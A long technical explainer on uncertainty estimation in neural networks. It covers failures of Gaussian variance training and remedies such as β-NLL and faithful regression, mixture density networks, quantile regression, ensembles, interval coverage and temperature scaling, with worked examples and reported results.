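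The collapse can also disturb the mean. Stirn and Knowles (2021), in *Variational Variance*, note that the gradient for the mean is proportional to 1/σ², so the variance in effect sets the mean's learning rate. As the fit improves and the variance falls, tiny errors cause larger and larger changes to the weights, whereas gradient descent normally needs smaller steps as it approaches a solution. To fix this, they treat the inverse variance as an unknown quantity with a prior distribution, which adds a penalty that keeps the variance away from zero.

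The predicted variance can collapse even when the mean does not overfit. Wong-Toi and colleagues observe that the loss becomes unstable if the predicted mean equals the observed value for even one training example. A smooth curve through noisy data is quite likely to pass exactly through at least one point, and a variance that is flexible enough can then shrink to zero there.

### Between memorising and a flat line

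Wong-Toi and colleagues therefore penalised large weights in both the mean network and a second network that predicts the inverse variance. They wrote the total as

ρ × loss + (1 − ρ) × [γ × penalty on the mean + (1 − γ) × penalty on the variance]

The value of ρ sets how much the data count compared with the penalties, and γ sets how much of the penalty falls on the mean. Both lie between 0 and 1. The team trained networks for many pairs of values and mapped the results in a phase diagram, a kind of chart physicists use to show at which temperatures and pressures a substance is solid, liquid or gas. They describe five regions in the diagram.

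| Penalties | Predicted mean | Predicted standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Very strong overall | Flat | Constant, at its starting value |
| Mostly on the mean | Flat | Adapts to the errors around the flat line |
| Weak overall, or mostly on the variance | Passes through the training points | Almost zero |
| Weak overall, and nearly all on the mean | Does not overfit | Matches each training residual exactly |
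| Balanced | Follows the data without overfitting | Follows the noise without overfitting |

The network can settle on a flat mean, even though a flat line fits most data badly, because a flexible variance lets it treat any pattern around the line as noise. It therefore loses little by ignoring the pattern. According to Wong-Toi and colleagues, even a tiny penalty on the mean can produce a flat line. When regularisation is weak, the boundary between a flat mean and a memorised one is sharp, so a small change to the settings can turn one failure into the other.

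The diagram had a similar shape for simulated data and for four public benchmarks, including ones for predicting the strength of concrete and the resistance of yacht hulls. To test whether the shape depended on the type of network, Wong-Toi and colleagues replaced the networks with arbitrary smooth functions and penalised steep slopes instead of large weights. They solved the resulting equations numerically and found the same regions, with softer boundaries. They also proved that the equations have no solution without a penalty, as expected for a loss with no minimum.

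The balanced region always crossed the diagram's diagonal, ρ = 1 − γ. A developer can therefore search along that line instead of the whole square. With 20 values of each setting, this means training 20 networks instead of 400. Training 20 networks is still a lot if each one is large, and the theory is not yet accurate enough to predict the best setting in advance.

Jordahn and colleagues doubt that penalizing the mean is the right solution for large networks. Tuning the penalties takes extra work, and they cite evidence that very large networks can keep improving on new data after fitting every training point. A penalty that prevents an exact fit might therefore make the predictions less accurate. They prefer to fit the mean without a penalty and fit the variance on other data.

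### When hard inputs look like noise

Training can also go wrong long before the network fits any point exactly. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, traced this problem to the two gradients of the loss:

- for the mean: (μ − y) / σ²
- for the variance: (σ² − (y − μ)²) / (2σ⁴)

An example pulls the predicted mean towards its observed value with a strength equal to its error divided by the predicted variance. Suppose the variance already matches the square of the error. An example with an error of 0.01 then has a variance of 0.0001 and pulls with a strength of 0.01 / 0.0001 = 100. An example with an error of 1 has a variance of 1 and pulls with a strength of 1, so the nearly perfect prediction has 100 times as much influence on training as the bad one. With a squared-error loss, the strengths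 would be 0.01 and 1, and the bad prediction would have 100 times as much influence.

Giving noisy examples less weight makes sense if the noise is real, because a single noisy value is weak evidence about the true mean. But early in training, errors are also large wherever the network hasn't yet learned the pattern. The predicted variance rises to match these errors, the examples lose influence, and the network learns the pattern even more slowly. Where the fit is already good, the predicted variance falls and the examples gain influence. Seitzer and colleagues call this "rich get richer". The true mean still gives the lowest expected loss, so the problem is in how training proceeds.

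Their simplest demonstration uses a sine curve with an amplitude of 0.4 and noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01. A network trained with squared error found the best fit after about 100,000 updates. A network trained with the Gaussian loss still fit the curve poorly after 10 million updates, and it predicted a wide spread where it had missed the curve.

The network first learned roughly the best straight line, with a variance that matched the large errors around it. This state is fairly stable because the errors above and below the line balance out. The network then began to fit the curve from the left, and the variance shrank there. Seitzer and colleagues show that the Gaussian loss trains the mean as squared error would on a sample where examples with a high predicted variance rarely appear. In the badly fitted region, the chance of drawing a given example fell to about 1 in 100,000,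 compared with 1 in 1,000 if all examples were equally likely. The features in the last hidden layer also stayed close to linear in that region, which made it harder for the network to produce a curve.

Most combinations of network size and learning rate gave a poor fit, so the failure wasn't due to an unlucky choice of settings. Larger networks and higher learning rates tended to do better.

In a second experiment, ObjectSlide, the network had to predict how an object in a simple one-dimensional world would move after an agent acted. With the Gaussian loss, it predicted easy cases very accurately but gave a share of the data a high variance and fitted it badly. Seitzer and colleagues found that these neglected examples were the most important ones to model correctly, because they contained the non-trivial physical interactions. The high variance correctly indicated that the predictions were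 poor, but it also made a learnable pattern look like noise.

### Giving hard inputs more weight

Seitzer and colleagues' remedy, β-NLL, multiplies each example's loss by σ^(2β), where β ranges from 0 to 1. The gradient for the mean becomes (μ − y) / σ^(2 − 2β). Setting β = 0 gives the ordinary Gaussian loss. If the predicted variances match the squared errors, examples with errors of 0.01 and 1 both have gradients of size 1 when β = 0.5. When β = 1, their gradients have sizes 0.01 and 1, as they would under squared error.

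The multiplier needs a "stop-gradient", an instruction to treat it as a constant when calculating gradients. Otherwise, the network could lower the loss by changing the multiplier. For β = 1, multiplying the loss by σ² gives ½σ² ln σ² + ½(y − μ)². The error term no longer contains the variance, so the best variance would be about 0.37 for every input, however large the errors. With the stop-gradient, the best variance is still the squared residual.

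As a result, the value of the loss no longer shows how good the network is. *Fault Detection in Solar Thermal Systems using Probabilistic Reconstructions* (2025) reports that the main part of the loss rose after an early minimum during training, even though the errors kept falling. Seitzer and colleagues recommend monitoring the ordinary negative log-likelihood instead, along with the root mean squared error (RMSE), which measures the typical size of the errors.

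They compared the losses on 12 small public data sets from the UCI repository and on ObjectSlide. For the UCI data, the table shows how often each loss had the lowest RMSE or statistically tied for it. A higher log-likelihood is better.

| Training loss | UCI: best or tied RMSE | ObjectSlide: RMSE | ObjectSlide: log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian (β = 0) | 5 of 12 | 0.0192 | 7.97 |
| β-NLL, β = 0.5 | 7 of 12 | 0.0064 | 9.28 |
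| β-NLL, β = 1 | 9 of 12 | 0.0074 | 6.58 |
| Squared error | 12 of 12 | 0.0068 | – |

On ObjectSlide, β = 0.5 cut the error to a third and improved the log-likelihood. On a simulated robot arm, it reduced the RMSE from 0.00163 to 0.00096, slightly below the 0.00103 from training with squared error. The UCI results were more mixed. No value of β matched squared error on all 12 data sets, and on the yacht data β = 0.5 raised the error from 1.22 to 2.35. For estimating distances in photographs of rooms, β = 0.5 barely changed the error and worsened the log-likelihood. Losses based on heavier-tailed distributions usually gave better log-likelihoods than β-NLL but less accurate means.

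Seitzer and colleagues suggest β = 0.5 as a starting point, and newer work often follows them. *The segmentation ceiling* (2026) uses this value to estimate from ultrasound how much blood the heart pumps with each beat. In the solar study, *Fault Detection in Solar Thermal Systems using Probabilistic Reconstructions*, networks trained with β = 0.5 detected faults somewhat better than those trained with β = 1 (F1 scores of 0.773 and 0.726). The F1 score combines the share of faults found with the share of alarms that are correct. Some dependence of the mean on the variance can therefore be useful.

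Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Homoscedasticity*, go further and give uncertain examples more weight than squared error does. They study data in which some values are rare, such as age-estimation photographs with few very old people. Errors on rare ages tend to be large, so the Gaussian loss weakens the learning signal where it is most needed. Their method, DUO, multiplies the squared error by 1 + wσ, where w is larger for rarer ages and a stop-gradient keeps σ constant. A separate loss trains the variance without affecting the predicted mean.

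On one collection of faces, the average error for the rarest ages fell from 13.4 years with ordinary squared error to 9.9 with DUO, while the error for common ages rose slightly, from 6.7 to 7.0. Part of the gain came from an additional term that rearranges the network's internal features; without it, the error for the rarest ages was 10.8. Balanced MSE, a simpler method that corrects for the rarity of labels, reduced that error to 9.7, although DUO did better on two other error measures. If a high variance comes from bad labels, however, giving those examples more weight makes the network fit the noise.

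### Protecting the mean

Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, start from the requirement that a network's predicted mean should be at least as accurate as that of the same network trained without a variance output. They call a network that meets this requirement faithful.

Their method makes two changes to training. It multiplies the mean's gradient by the variance, which cancels the division by σ² and leaves the gradient of squared error. It also stops the variance's gradient from changing the layers that both outputs share. β-NLL with β = 1 makes only the first change, so the variance's gradient can still change the shared layers.

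With both changes, the mean and the shared layers receive the same updates as in a network without a variance output, provided that both networks start from the same weights and see the data in the same order. The predicted means are therefore guaranteed to be the same too. The variance head learns from the residuals and features that the rest of the network produces.

Stirn and colleagues tested faithful training on 11 UCI data sets. On the naval propulsion data, the RMSE was 0.533 with the ordinary Gaussian loss, 0.159 with β = 0.5, 0.026 with β = 1 and 0.025 with faithful training. Making only one of faithful training's two changes gave 0.207 or 0.581, so both were necessary. The ordinary Gaussian loss matched the best mean predictions on only one of the 11 data sets.

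The predicted variances were less consistently good. On the Boston housing data, the log-likelihood was −17.4 with faithful training and −2.0 with the ordinary loss, even though faithful training had the more accurate mean. A value of −17.4 means that some prices fell far outside the predicted spread, so protecting the mean from the variance doesn't prevent the variance from becoming much too small. β-NLL had similar problems. With β = 1, its log-likelihood on a carbon nanotube data set was about −98,000.

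Results for the same loss can also differ greatly between studies. On the yacht data, Stirn and colleagues measured an RMSE of 0.023 for β-NLL, or a mean squared error of 0.0005. Wong-Toi and colleagues compared β-NLL with their own search for penalties on the same data, and reported a mean squared error of about 340 for β-NLL and 0.01 for their method. Both teams had scaled the data so that always predicting the average would score about 1, so 340 suggests that training failed. On power-plant data, the two methods were nearly equal, at 0.04 and 0.03. Such comparisons reflect the training set-up as much as the loss.

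A faithful network predicts exactly the same mean as a network without a variance output, so its mean can't be better either. In some cases this makes it less accurate than a network trained another way. Stirn and colleagues predicted how well CRISPR-Cas13, a tool for switching off genes, acts on different targets. On one data set, β = 0.5 gave an RMSE of 0.272, against 0.279 for faithful training. *Halo* (2026), a study of forecasting, also presents evidence that learning the spread can improve the forecast itself, even for users who only need a single number. One plausible reason is that training gives less weight to values that really are noisy.

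Another drawback is that the shared layers may discard information the variance head needs. Jordahn and colleagues give the example of data where the mean depends only on one input, x₁, and the noise only on another, x₂. A network that learns features only for the mean is not trained to keep information about x₂. When they predicted chemical properties of small molecules, faithful training often gave the worst likelihoods of the methods they compared, although its means were about as accurate as those of the other methods.

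An older solution is to train the mean first. Nix and Weigend recommended a warm-up period with a fixed variance, and *Estimation of temperature and precipitation uncertainties using quantile neural networks* (2026) still uses one for its mean-and-variance networks. Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg (2019) used separate networks for the mean and variance. They trained only the mean for the first half of training and then alternated between the two, because residuals are a poor measure of the noise until the predicted mean is reasonably good.

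Using separate networks for the mean and the variance lets the variance network learn its own features, but Stirn and colleagues list several disadvantages. A developer has to decide when the mean network has finished training, and stopping too early leads to poor results. The two networks also learn many of the same features. For photographs, both would need to learn to detect edges.

### Fitting the variance on fresh data

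All these methods can still fit the variance to residuals on the examples used to train the mean, and those residuals are smaller than the residuals on new data. *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) tests whether a different loss is enough to solve this problem in neural posterior estimation, which trains a network on simulations to infer the simulator's unknown settings from its output. Networks trained with either β-NLL (β = 1) or a stop-gradient loss based on faithful training remained overconfident. Cross-fitting instead fits the variance to residuals on examples left out of the mean's training. β-NLL closed less than a tenth of the gap in log-likelihood between ordinary training and cross-fitting.

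Jordahn and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They train an ordinary network with squared error, freeze it, and then fit the variance on examples held out from training. Nix and Weigend used a similar step for small networks in the 1990s, but then trained the mean and variance together. Jordahn and colleagues leave out this joint training, so their method also works on a network that has already been trained.

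One method avoids the problem of missing features by attaching a simple linear variance head to every layer of the frozen network, because earlier layers may still contain information that the mean doesn't need. Each head predicts its own variance, and the final distribution is an average of Gaussians with these variances and the same mean. The method needs only one pass through the main network.

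For one of the molecular energies, the negative log-likelihood on test data was −3.46 with this method, −2.93 with the ordinary Gaussian loss, −2.86 with β-NLL and −2.32 with faithful training (lower is better). The competing methods also used the held-out data, to fit a single factor that rescaled all their variances. Without this factor, their variances were close to zero and their likelihoods extremely poor. On another of the energies, the new method needed only 200 held-out examples, about 0.2% of the training data, to outperform the others. β-NLL did better on California house prices, at 0.434 against 0.519.

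The method is most useful for networks that would take too much computation to retrain. Jordahn and colleagues applied it to UMA, a chemistry model whose training data included 100 million molecules. Replacing one constant variance for all molecules with the method's variances lowered the negative log-likelihood from 0.29 to −1.36 and did not change the model's predictions.

### How common are badly fitted means?

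Jordahn and colleagues did not see the problem that Seitzer and colleagues had described, although they expected to. Networks trained with the ordinary Gaussian loss predicted about as accurately as those trained with squared error, and sometimes better. In estimating ages from photographs, for example, the average errors were 4.86 and 4.88 years. The predicted variances were far too small before rescaling, but they often ranked the inputs in the right order.

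Jordahn and colleagues suggest that poor mean predictions in earlier work may come from stopping training too soon. Developers often stop when the negative log-likelihood on held-out data is at its lowest. If the variances have begun to collapse, that low point can come while the mean is still improving. Jordahn and colleagues instead stopped when the mean was at its best.

However, early stopping can't explain the sine experiment, where the fit was still poor after 10 million updates. *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026) also found that longer training helps only partly. It tested several remedies for unstable training on Kin8nm, a benchmark about the movements of a simulated robot arm, and measured their stability with R², where 1 is the best possible score. The ordinary method scored 0.158. Training for 2,000 passes through the data scored 0.511, choosing the best of ten separate runs scored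 0.583, and changing the loss to β-NLL with β = 0.5 scored 0.948. On two other data sets, β-NLL raised the score from 0.825 to 0.989 and from 0.530 to 0.976.

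## What does a predicted standard deviation leave out?

Even when a regression network avoids all these training failures and minimises the Gaussian loss, its predictions can mislead users. The predicted mean and standard deviation may both be correct, but many distributions share them, and some look nothing like a bell curve. The predicted variance also leaves out any uncertainty about the predicted mean.

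### When the bell curve is the wrong shape

Suppose an outcome is close to +1 half the time and close to −1 the other half, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around each value. The best-fitting Gaussian has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of almost exactly 1. Its density is highest at 0, where almost no outcomes fall, and about 40% lower at +1 and −1, where the outcomes cluster.

The simplest remedy is a network that outputs the parameters of a different distribution. In *Predicting Surgery Duration with Neural Heteroscedastic Regression*, Ng, Gabriel and colleagues (2017) tried this on 86,796 operations at a large US hospital. Durations had a long right tail, since an operation can run hours over but can't have a negative duration. A Gaussian is symmetric and gives some probability to negative durations.

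The networks received information available before each operation, such as the procedure, the surgeon and the patient's age. Ng and colleagues compared the Gaussian with the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, and with the gamma distribution, which allows only positive values and has a long right tail. For the Gaussian and the Laplace, they also trained versions with the same spread for every operation. Lower values are better in both columns of results.

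| Distribution | Spread | RMSE (minutes) | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Fixed | 43.5 | 1.110 |
| Gaussian | Predicted | 44.0 | 0.733 |
| Laplace | Fixed | 44.2 | 1.062 |
| Laplace | Predicted | 45.1 | 0.503 |
| Gamma | Predicted | 43.4 | 0.467 |

Predicting the spread lowered the Gaussian's negative log-likelihood by 0.38, so the density at the actual duration was typically about 46% higher. Replacing the Gaussian with the gamma distribution lowered the negative log-likelihood by another 0.27, which raised the density by about a further 30%. The RMSE hardly changed, so a developer comparing only point predictions would have had little reason to prefer one distribution over another.

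The choice of distribution did affect scheduling. A hospital that considers overruns worse than idle rooms can book each operation for a high percentile of its predicted duration. When a minute of overrun and a minute of idle time were weighted differently, the gamma network gave the best schedules. When they were weighted equally, only the median mattered, and the Laplace network with a fixed spread did best.

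### Several bell curves at once

A gamma distribution has at most one peak, so it can't describe outcomes that cluster around both +1 and −1. Bishop (1994), in *Mixture Density Networks*, solved this by combining several Gaussians. For each component k, the network outputs a weight πₖ, a mean μₖ and a standard deviation σₖ, and the predicted density is

p(y | x) = Σₖ πₖ(x) × N(y; μₖ(x), σₖ²(x))

Here N is the Gaussian density, and the weights come from a softmax. The loss is the negative log of the whole sum. In the example, using two equally weighted components with means of +1 and −1 and standard deviations of 0.1 lowers the average loss from 1.42 to −0.19. Both values include the constant that training can ignore.

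Bishop tested the idea on a simulated robot arm with two links. The network had to find the two joint angles that would put the end of the arm at a target position. The arm can reach some positions with its elbow either up or down. A network trained with squared error learned the average of the two solutions, a straight arm that reaches past the target. Its typical positioning error was 0.0578, for an arm of total length 1. A mixture of two Gaussians reduced the error to 0.0053. A single Gaussian with the right variance would have shown a wide spread at positions with two solutions, but its mean would still have sent the arm to the wrong place.

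A developer has to choose the number of components, which should be at least the number of separate solutions. On a problem with three solutions, Bishop found that five components gave almost the same result as three, because the network can give extra components a very small weight or make several of them coincide.

A more serious fault is that training may leave useful components unused. Chen, Bayrooti and Morad (2026), in *Learning Mixture Density via Natural Gradient Expectation Maximization*, trained two-component networks on data that followed one of two mirror-image sine waves with equal probability. Each component should have a weight of 0.5, which gives the weights an entropy of 0.693. With the ordinary loss, the average entropy over five runs was between 0.41 and 0.56, depending on the learning rate. Those averages, and the large differences between runs, are consistent with one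 or two of the five runs putting all the weight on a single component. Such a network predicts one wide Gaussian that covers both waves.

Fitting one wide component over several peaks can be a local minimum of the loss, where small changes to the network's parameters don't improve the fit. The component also moves slowly, because the gradient for its mean is divided by its large variance. Chen and colleagues scale each component's gradients up in proportion to its variance, which for a single Gaussian amounts to β-NLL with β = 1. Their networks then learned equal weights at every learning rate in the sine test. With a standard optimiser, the method improved the likelihood on two public data sets and worsened it on a third, Boston housing, where the network overfitted. Regularisation is a weaker remedy. *Overcoming Limitations of Mixture Density Networks* (2019) found that it helped training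 but did not stop the collapse.

### Quantiles instead of a density

Quantile regression makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The network outputs values that the outcome should stay below with given probabilities. The 0.9 quantile of tomorrow's rainfall, for example, is the amount that the rainfall has a 90% chance of staying below. For a quantile level q and a prediction u, the training loss, called the pinball loss, is

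- q × (y − u) if the outcome y is above u
- (1 − q) × (u − y) if y is below u

At q = 0.9, the loss is 9 for a prediction that is 10 mm too low and 1 for a prediction that is 10 mm too high. Raising the prediction u slightly lowers the loss by q per millimetre for each outcome above u and raises it by 1 − q per millimetre for each outcome below. These changes balance, and the average loss is lowest, when the share of outcomes below u is exactly q. At q = 0.5, the loss is half the absolute error, and the best prediction is the median.

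One network can output many quantiles if it is trained on the sum of their losses. In the example with +1 and −1, quantiles below 0.5 would lie near −1 and those above 0.5 near +1, so the empty middle would appear as a jump. But the outputs don't describe anything beyond the outermost quantiles, so if the highest one for rainfall is the 0.95 quantile, it doesn't show how much rain could fall on the wettest 5% of days.

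The predicted quantiles can also cross. Suppose a network puts the 0.3 quantile of a patient's survival time at 7 years and the 0.7 quantile at 5 years. The probability of dying between years 5 and 7 would then be 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. *A PyTorch Framework for Scalable Non-Crossing Quantile Regression* (2025) calls crossing "a fundamental validity failure" wherever users need a valid distribution.

Crossing can be common. *Crossing-Free Probabilistic K-Line Forecasts Without Retraining* (2026) predicts quantiles of a share's opening, highest, lowest and closing prices. For BMW shares, 82% of the test forecasts contained at least one crossing. A correction after training removed every crossing but left the average pinball loss unchanged at 0.39, so most of the crossings were probably small.

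Some networks are built so that their predicted quantiles can't cross. In *Non-Crossing Deep Quantile Regression for Distributional Survival Prediction*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2026) use a network that predicts the lowest quantile of a patient's survival time and then the gaps between successive quantiles. The network passes each gap through a function that returns only positive numbers, so the quantiles are always in order.

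*Estimation of temperature and precipitation uncertainties using quantile neural networks* instead adds a penalty to the loss whenever a quantile exceeds the next one. On one simulated data set, this reduced the share of forecasts with crossings from over 25% to under 3%. Positive gaps eliminated crossings on the same data but tended to give less accurate quantiles, probably because adding up many gaps made training unstable. Huang and colleagues found lower pinball losses than competing survival models whenever the distribution was asymmetric. But their networks also had a different architecture, so the positive gaps may not explain the improvement.

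The weather study compared quantile networks with networks that predict the mean and variance of a Gaussian, using daily maximum temperatures from 1,501 weather stations and satellite measurements of rainfall. The Gaussian described the temperatures relatively well, but the quantile network was much better for rainfall. Rainfall can't be negative, and a Gaussian with a mean of 2 mm and a standard deviation of 3 mm gives a 25% probability to values below zero.

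### Doubt about the mean itself

A more flexible distribution still doesn't include the network's uncertainty about its own prediction. Suppose three networks, trained on the same data from different starting weights, predict means of 1, 2 and 3 for the same input, each with a variance of 0.25. The law of total variance combines them:

Var(y | x) = E[σ²(x)] + Var[μ(x)]

The first term is the average of the predicted variances, which is 0.25. The second is the variance of the predicted means. They are 1, 0 and 1 away from their average of 2, so their variance is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3 ≈ 0.67. The total variance is 0.92, which gives a standard deviation of 0.96. Each network outputs only its own variance of 0.25, a standard deviation of 0.5, which doesn't show that the other two predict different means.

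Bishop's formula for the variance of a mixture has the same form. A single mixture density network could output three equally weighted components with means of 1, 2 and 3 and reach the same total of 0.92. That network would be predicting that outcomes cluster around three values. Three networks that disagree may each be predicting a single cluster, and at most one of them can be right. The total variance doesn't distinguish these situations.

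The missing second term matters most where there are no training data. The loss is a sum over training examples, so it doesn't depend on the variance that the network predicts in a gap between them. Suppose the training inputs lie between 0 and 1 and between 2 and 3. A developer could add three hidden units to the part of the network that outputs the log-variance, so that it increases by

c × [r(x − 1) − 2r(x − 1.5) + r(x − 2)]

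Here r(z) equals z if z is positive and zero otherwise, as in many standard networks. The sum is zero for every input up to 1 and from 2 onwards, but it equals c/2 at x = 1.5. The training loss is therefore the same for every value of c. If the original standard deviation at 1.5 was 0.1, setting c = 8 changes it to 0.74 and c = −8 changes it to 0.014, and all three fit the training data equally well.

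Penalties on large weights favour smooth functions, so the predicted standard deviation in a narrow gap in the training data is likely to resemble the values on either side. This may be a good estimate of the noise there. But the predicted mean in the gap is also a guess, and if it is wrong, a standard deviation that describes only the noise will understate the error.

Comparing several networks can reveal this kind of ignorance. In *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity*, Abbas, Sokota and colleagues (2020) trained networks on 5,000 points from the curve y = x + sin(4x) + sin(13x), with x between −1 and 2. In an ensemble of large networks, the predictions matched the curve inside this interval but differed widely from one another outside it, so the second term of the total variance rose where the data ended. The paper's evidence for a single network's predicted variance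 concerns only inputs inside the interval.

### When the variance measures a bad fit

Because the predicted variance is fitted to the network's errors, it includes any misfit of the mean as well as the noise. At a given input,

expected squared error = variance of the noise + (true mean − predicted mean)²

If the noise has a variance of 1 and the predicted mean is off by 2, the best predicted variance is 1 + 4 = 5. A user would see a standard deviation of about 2.2 instead of 1 and couldn't tell that most of the variance comes from the model's error in the mean.

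Abbas and colleagues isolated this effect by using a curve with no noise. Networks with a single hidden layer could not fit it everywhere, and they predicted a large variance where they missed it. All of that variance came from the misfit. Ensembles of the same small networks failed to flag these errors. Networks with the same limitations can converge on the same wrong curve and so disagree little.

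The extra variance can be useful for someone who only wants to know when to distrust a prediction. Abbas and colleagues used this variance in Acrobot, a simulation loosely based on a gymnast swinging on a high bar, in which a program learns by trial and error. The program trained a network to predict the effects of its actions, so that it could plan several steps ahead. When the network was very small, planning with every prediction ruined learning. Giving less weight to predictions with a high variance prevented this, and the program needed less experience than one that didn't plan at all. Giving less weight to predictions on which an ensemble disagreed worked at first, but performance collapsed later in training.

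Abbas and colleagues then added the two variances for an ensemble of 20 small networks, as in the law of total variance. Throughout training, the total followed the actual squared errors more closely than either variance alone. An engineer still can't use the predicted variance alone to find out why the errors are large, because it would be equally high for a poor sensor and a network that is too small.

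### Checking predicted intervals

A mean and a standard deviation imply an interval for any chosen probability. With a Gaussian, the 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the mean. Its coverage is the share of new outcomes that fall inside it, which should be 90%. Sharpness is how narrow the intervals are. Intervals with perfect coverage can still be too wide to be useful, just as a forecast of a 30% chance of rain every morning can be right on average without distinguishing wet days from dry ones.

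A fair comparison therefore has to account for both properties. *Estimation of temperature and precipitation uncertainties using quantile neural networks* uses the continuous ranked probability score, a strictly proper scoring rule that penalises intervals for missing the outcome and for being needlessly wide. For evenly spaced quantiles, this score is approximately twice the average pinball loss.

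Correct coverage at one level doesn't guarantee that the predicted distribution has the right shape. In the example with +1 and −1, the Gaussian's 90% interval contains every outcome, but the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, which should contain 38% of them, contains practically none. The weather study checks all levels together. Its 19 predicted quantiles divide the possible values into 20 bins, and each bin should contain 5% of the outcomes. With 1,000 test examples, chance alone makes a bin's share differ from 5% by about 0.7 percentage points, so differences much larger than that indicate a miscalibrated distribution.

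Like the expected calibration error, average coverage can hide errors that cancel out across inputs. Ng and colleagues found that, among the 30 most common procedures, the durations of epidural injections varied least, while those of major burn surgery were among the most variable. Suppose two equally common procedures have bell-shaped durations with standard deviations of 10 and 30 minutes. If a hospital allows 38.5 minutes either side of the mean for both, the intervals contain 90% of all durations, but nearly 100% for the first procedure and only 80% for the second, which is more likely to disrupt the schedule.

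Predicting a separate standard deviation for each operation can reduce this problem, but the predictions may still be too large for some groups and too small for others. Conformal prediction, a correction applied after training, guarantees coverage only on average in its standard form. The exact same inputs rarely recur, so a developer has to check coverage within groups, such as all patients with the same procedure or with similarly wide intervals. But in a group of 50, the measured coverage of even a perfect 90% interval typically differs from 90% by about 4 percentage points.

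Medical data make the check even harder. Huang and colleagues report that their intervals came closer to the intended coverage than competing methods did in all six groups of patients they studied. But the smallest group had only 144 patients, and for 67% of them observation ended before the event of interest occurred. That leaves fewer than 50 known survival times, too few to show whether the intervals are right for any particular kind of patient.

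## Can wrong confidences be corrected after training?

Errors in a network's confidence are often regular enough for a developer to correct them without changing the network's weights. Such corrections are called post-hoc calibration. The developer compares the network's outputs with the correct answers on held-out data and uses the comparison to adjust later outputs. These adjustments work well on average for new data of the same kind, but less well for individual inputs or for data that have changed.

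### Dividing the logits by one number

Temperature scaling is the most popular correction for classifiers. The developer freezes the network, computes its logits z for the held-out examples, and finds the single number T, called the temperature, that gives softmax(z/T) the lowest average negative log-likelihood on those examples. For every later input, the developer divides all the logits by T before applying softmax.

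Dividing logits of 4, 2 and 0 by a temperature of 2 gives 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities change from 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016 to 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Dividing by a positive number never changes the order of the logits, so the first class still has the highest probability and accuracy stays the same. Temperatures below 1 raise confidence, so the method can also correct an underconfident network.

The held-out data determine how large T should be. Suppose again that 75% of images with these logits belong to the first class and 25% to the second. The average loss is 0.643 at T = 1 and 0.658 at T = 2, so halving the logits is too strong a correction. The loss is lowest, at 0.617, when T is about 1.32, which gives the first class a probability of 0.79.

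*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that at the best temperature, the average loss on the held-out data equals the average entropy of the predictions. The entropy is the loss one would expect if the probabilities were right. Before correction, the example has an entropy of 0.44 but a loss of 0.64, a sign of overconfidence. At T ≈ 1.32, both are 0.62.

The corrected probability of 0.79 is still above 0.75, because a single T can't match three probabilities at once. A developer who cares mainly about confidence can instead choose the T at which average confidence equals accuracy, a method that Mattei and Loureiro credit to Clarté and colleagues. In the example, this gives T ≈ 1.50 and a confidence of exactly 0.75, but the loss is slightly higher, at 0.621.

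### Simple and flexible corrections compared

Guo and colleagues compared temperature scaling with several more flexible corrections, including isotonic regression and matrix scaling.

Isotonic regression replaces each confidence with a value from a step function that never decreases. Suppose the held-out predictions form four groups of equal size with confidences of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the network is right on 50%, 65%, 60% and 80% of them. Accuracy falls between the second group and the third, so the method merges them and maps both 0.7 and 0.8 to 0.625. Unlike temperature scaling, it can lower some confidences and raise others. With many classes, Guo and colleagues fit a separate function for each class and rescale the results to add up to one, which can change the predicted class.

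Matrix scaling multiplies the logits by a full matrix and adds an offset for each class, so the developer has to fit 10,100 numbers for 100 classes. The table gives the expected calibration error for five of the networks.

| Network and data | No correction | Temperature scaling | Isotonic regression | Matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 with stochastic depth, CIFAR-100 | 0.1267 | 0.0096 | 0.0416 | 0.2009 |
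| LeNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.0485 | 0.0202 | 0.0235 | 0.1324 |
| DenseNet-161, ImageNet | 0.0628 | 0.0199 | 0.0518 | Did not converge |
| TreeLSTM, film reviews | 0.0663 | 0.0184 | 0.0165 | 0.0184 |
| Averaging network, Reuters news | 0.0085 | 0.0091 | 0.0115 | 0.0158 |

For a ResNet trained with stochastic depth, which skips randomly chosen layers during training, fitting one number removed more than 90% of the calibration error. Matrix scaling increased the error because it overfitted the 5,000 held-out images. On the Reuters articles, the network was already well calibrated, so no correction could improve it much.

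Guo and colleagues also tried a version with a separate factor and offset for each class. The fitted factors were almost identical, so the networks' overconfidence was nearly the same for every class. Mattei and Loureiro later judged matrix scaling more favourably, reporting that it can compete with temperature scaling if the developer carefully penalises extreme values.

### What temperature scaling guarantees

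Mattei and Loureiro collect and prove several properties that help explain the method's popularity. The loss is a convex function of 1/T, so every local minimum is also a global one. It has exactly one minimum as long as the network gets at least one held-out example wrong, and any standard search will find it. Guo and colleagues found it in a fraction of a second.

However, if the network gets every held-out example right, the loss keeps falling as the temperature T approaches zero, and the correction would make every later prediction certain. With little data, a perfect score can easily happen by chance. A network that is right 98% of the time has a 36% chance of making no errors on 50 examples. Mattei and Loureiro suggest ruling out temperatures below 1, but that would also prevent correcting underconfident networks such as ConvNeXt. Another option they mention is to smooth the held-out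 labels slightly.

Raising the temperature always increases the entropy of a classifier's prediction, along with most other reasonable measures of its spread. Of all distributions with a given entropy, temperature scaling produces the one closest to the original in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Mattei and Loureiro also prove that temperature scaling is the only linear correction that never changes the predicted class, so any more flexible correction must be nonlinear or risk changing some answers. The ideal correction is usually nonlinear even in very simple cases, so temperature scaling is usually not the best one. Researchers still don't know why adjusting a single number works so well in practice.

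The guarantee about entropy applies to a single prediction. A language model generates text as a series of predictions, and users normally apply the temperature to each one separately. Mattei and Loureiro give a two-step example in which raising the temperature makes the whole sequence less varied. If a higher temperature makes the model more likely to choose a first word that has only one likely continuation, the second word can lose more variety than the first gains.

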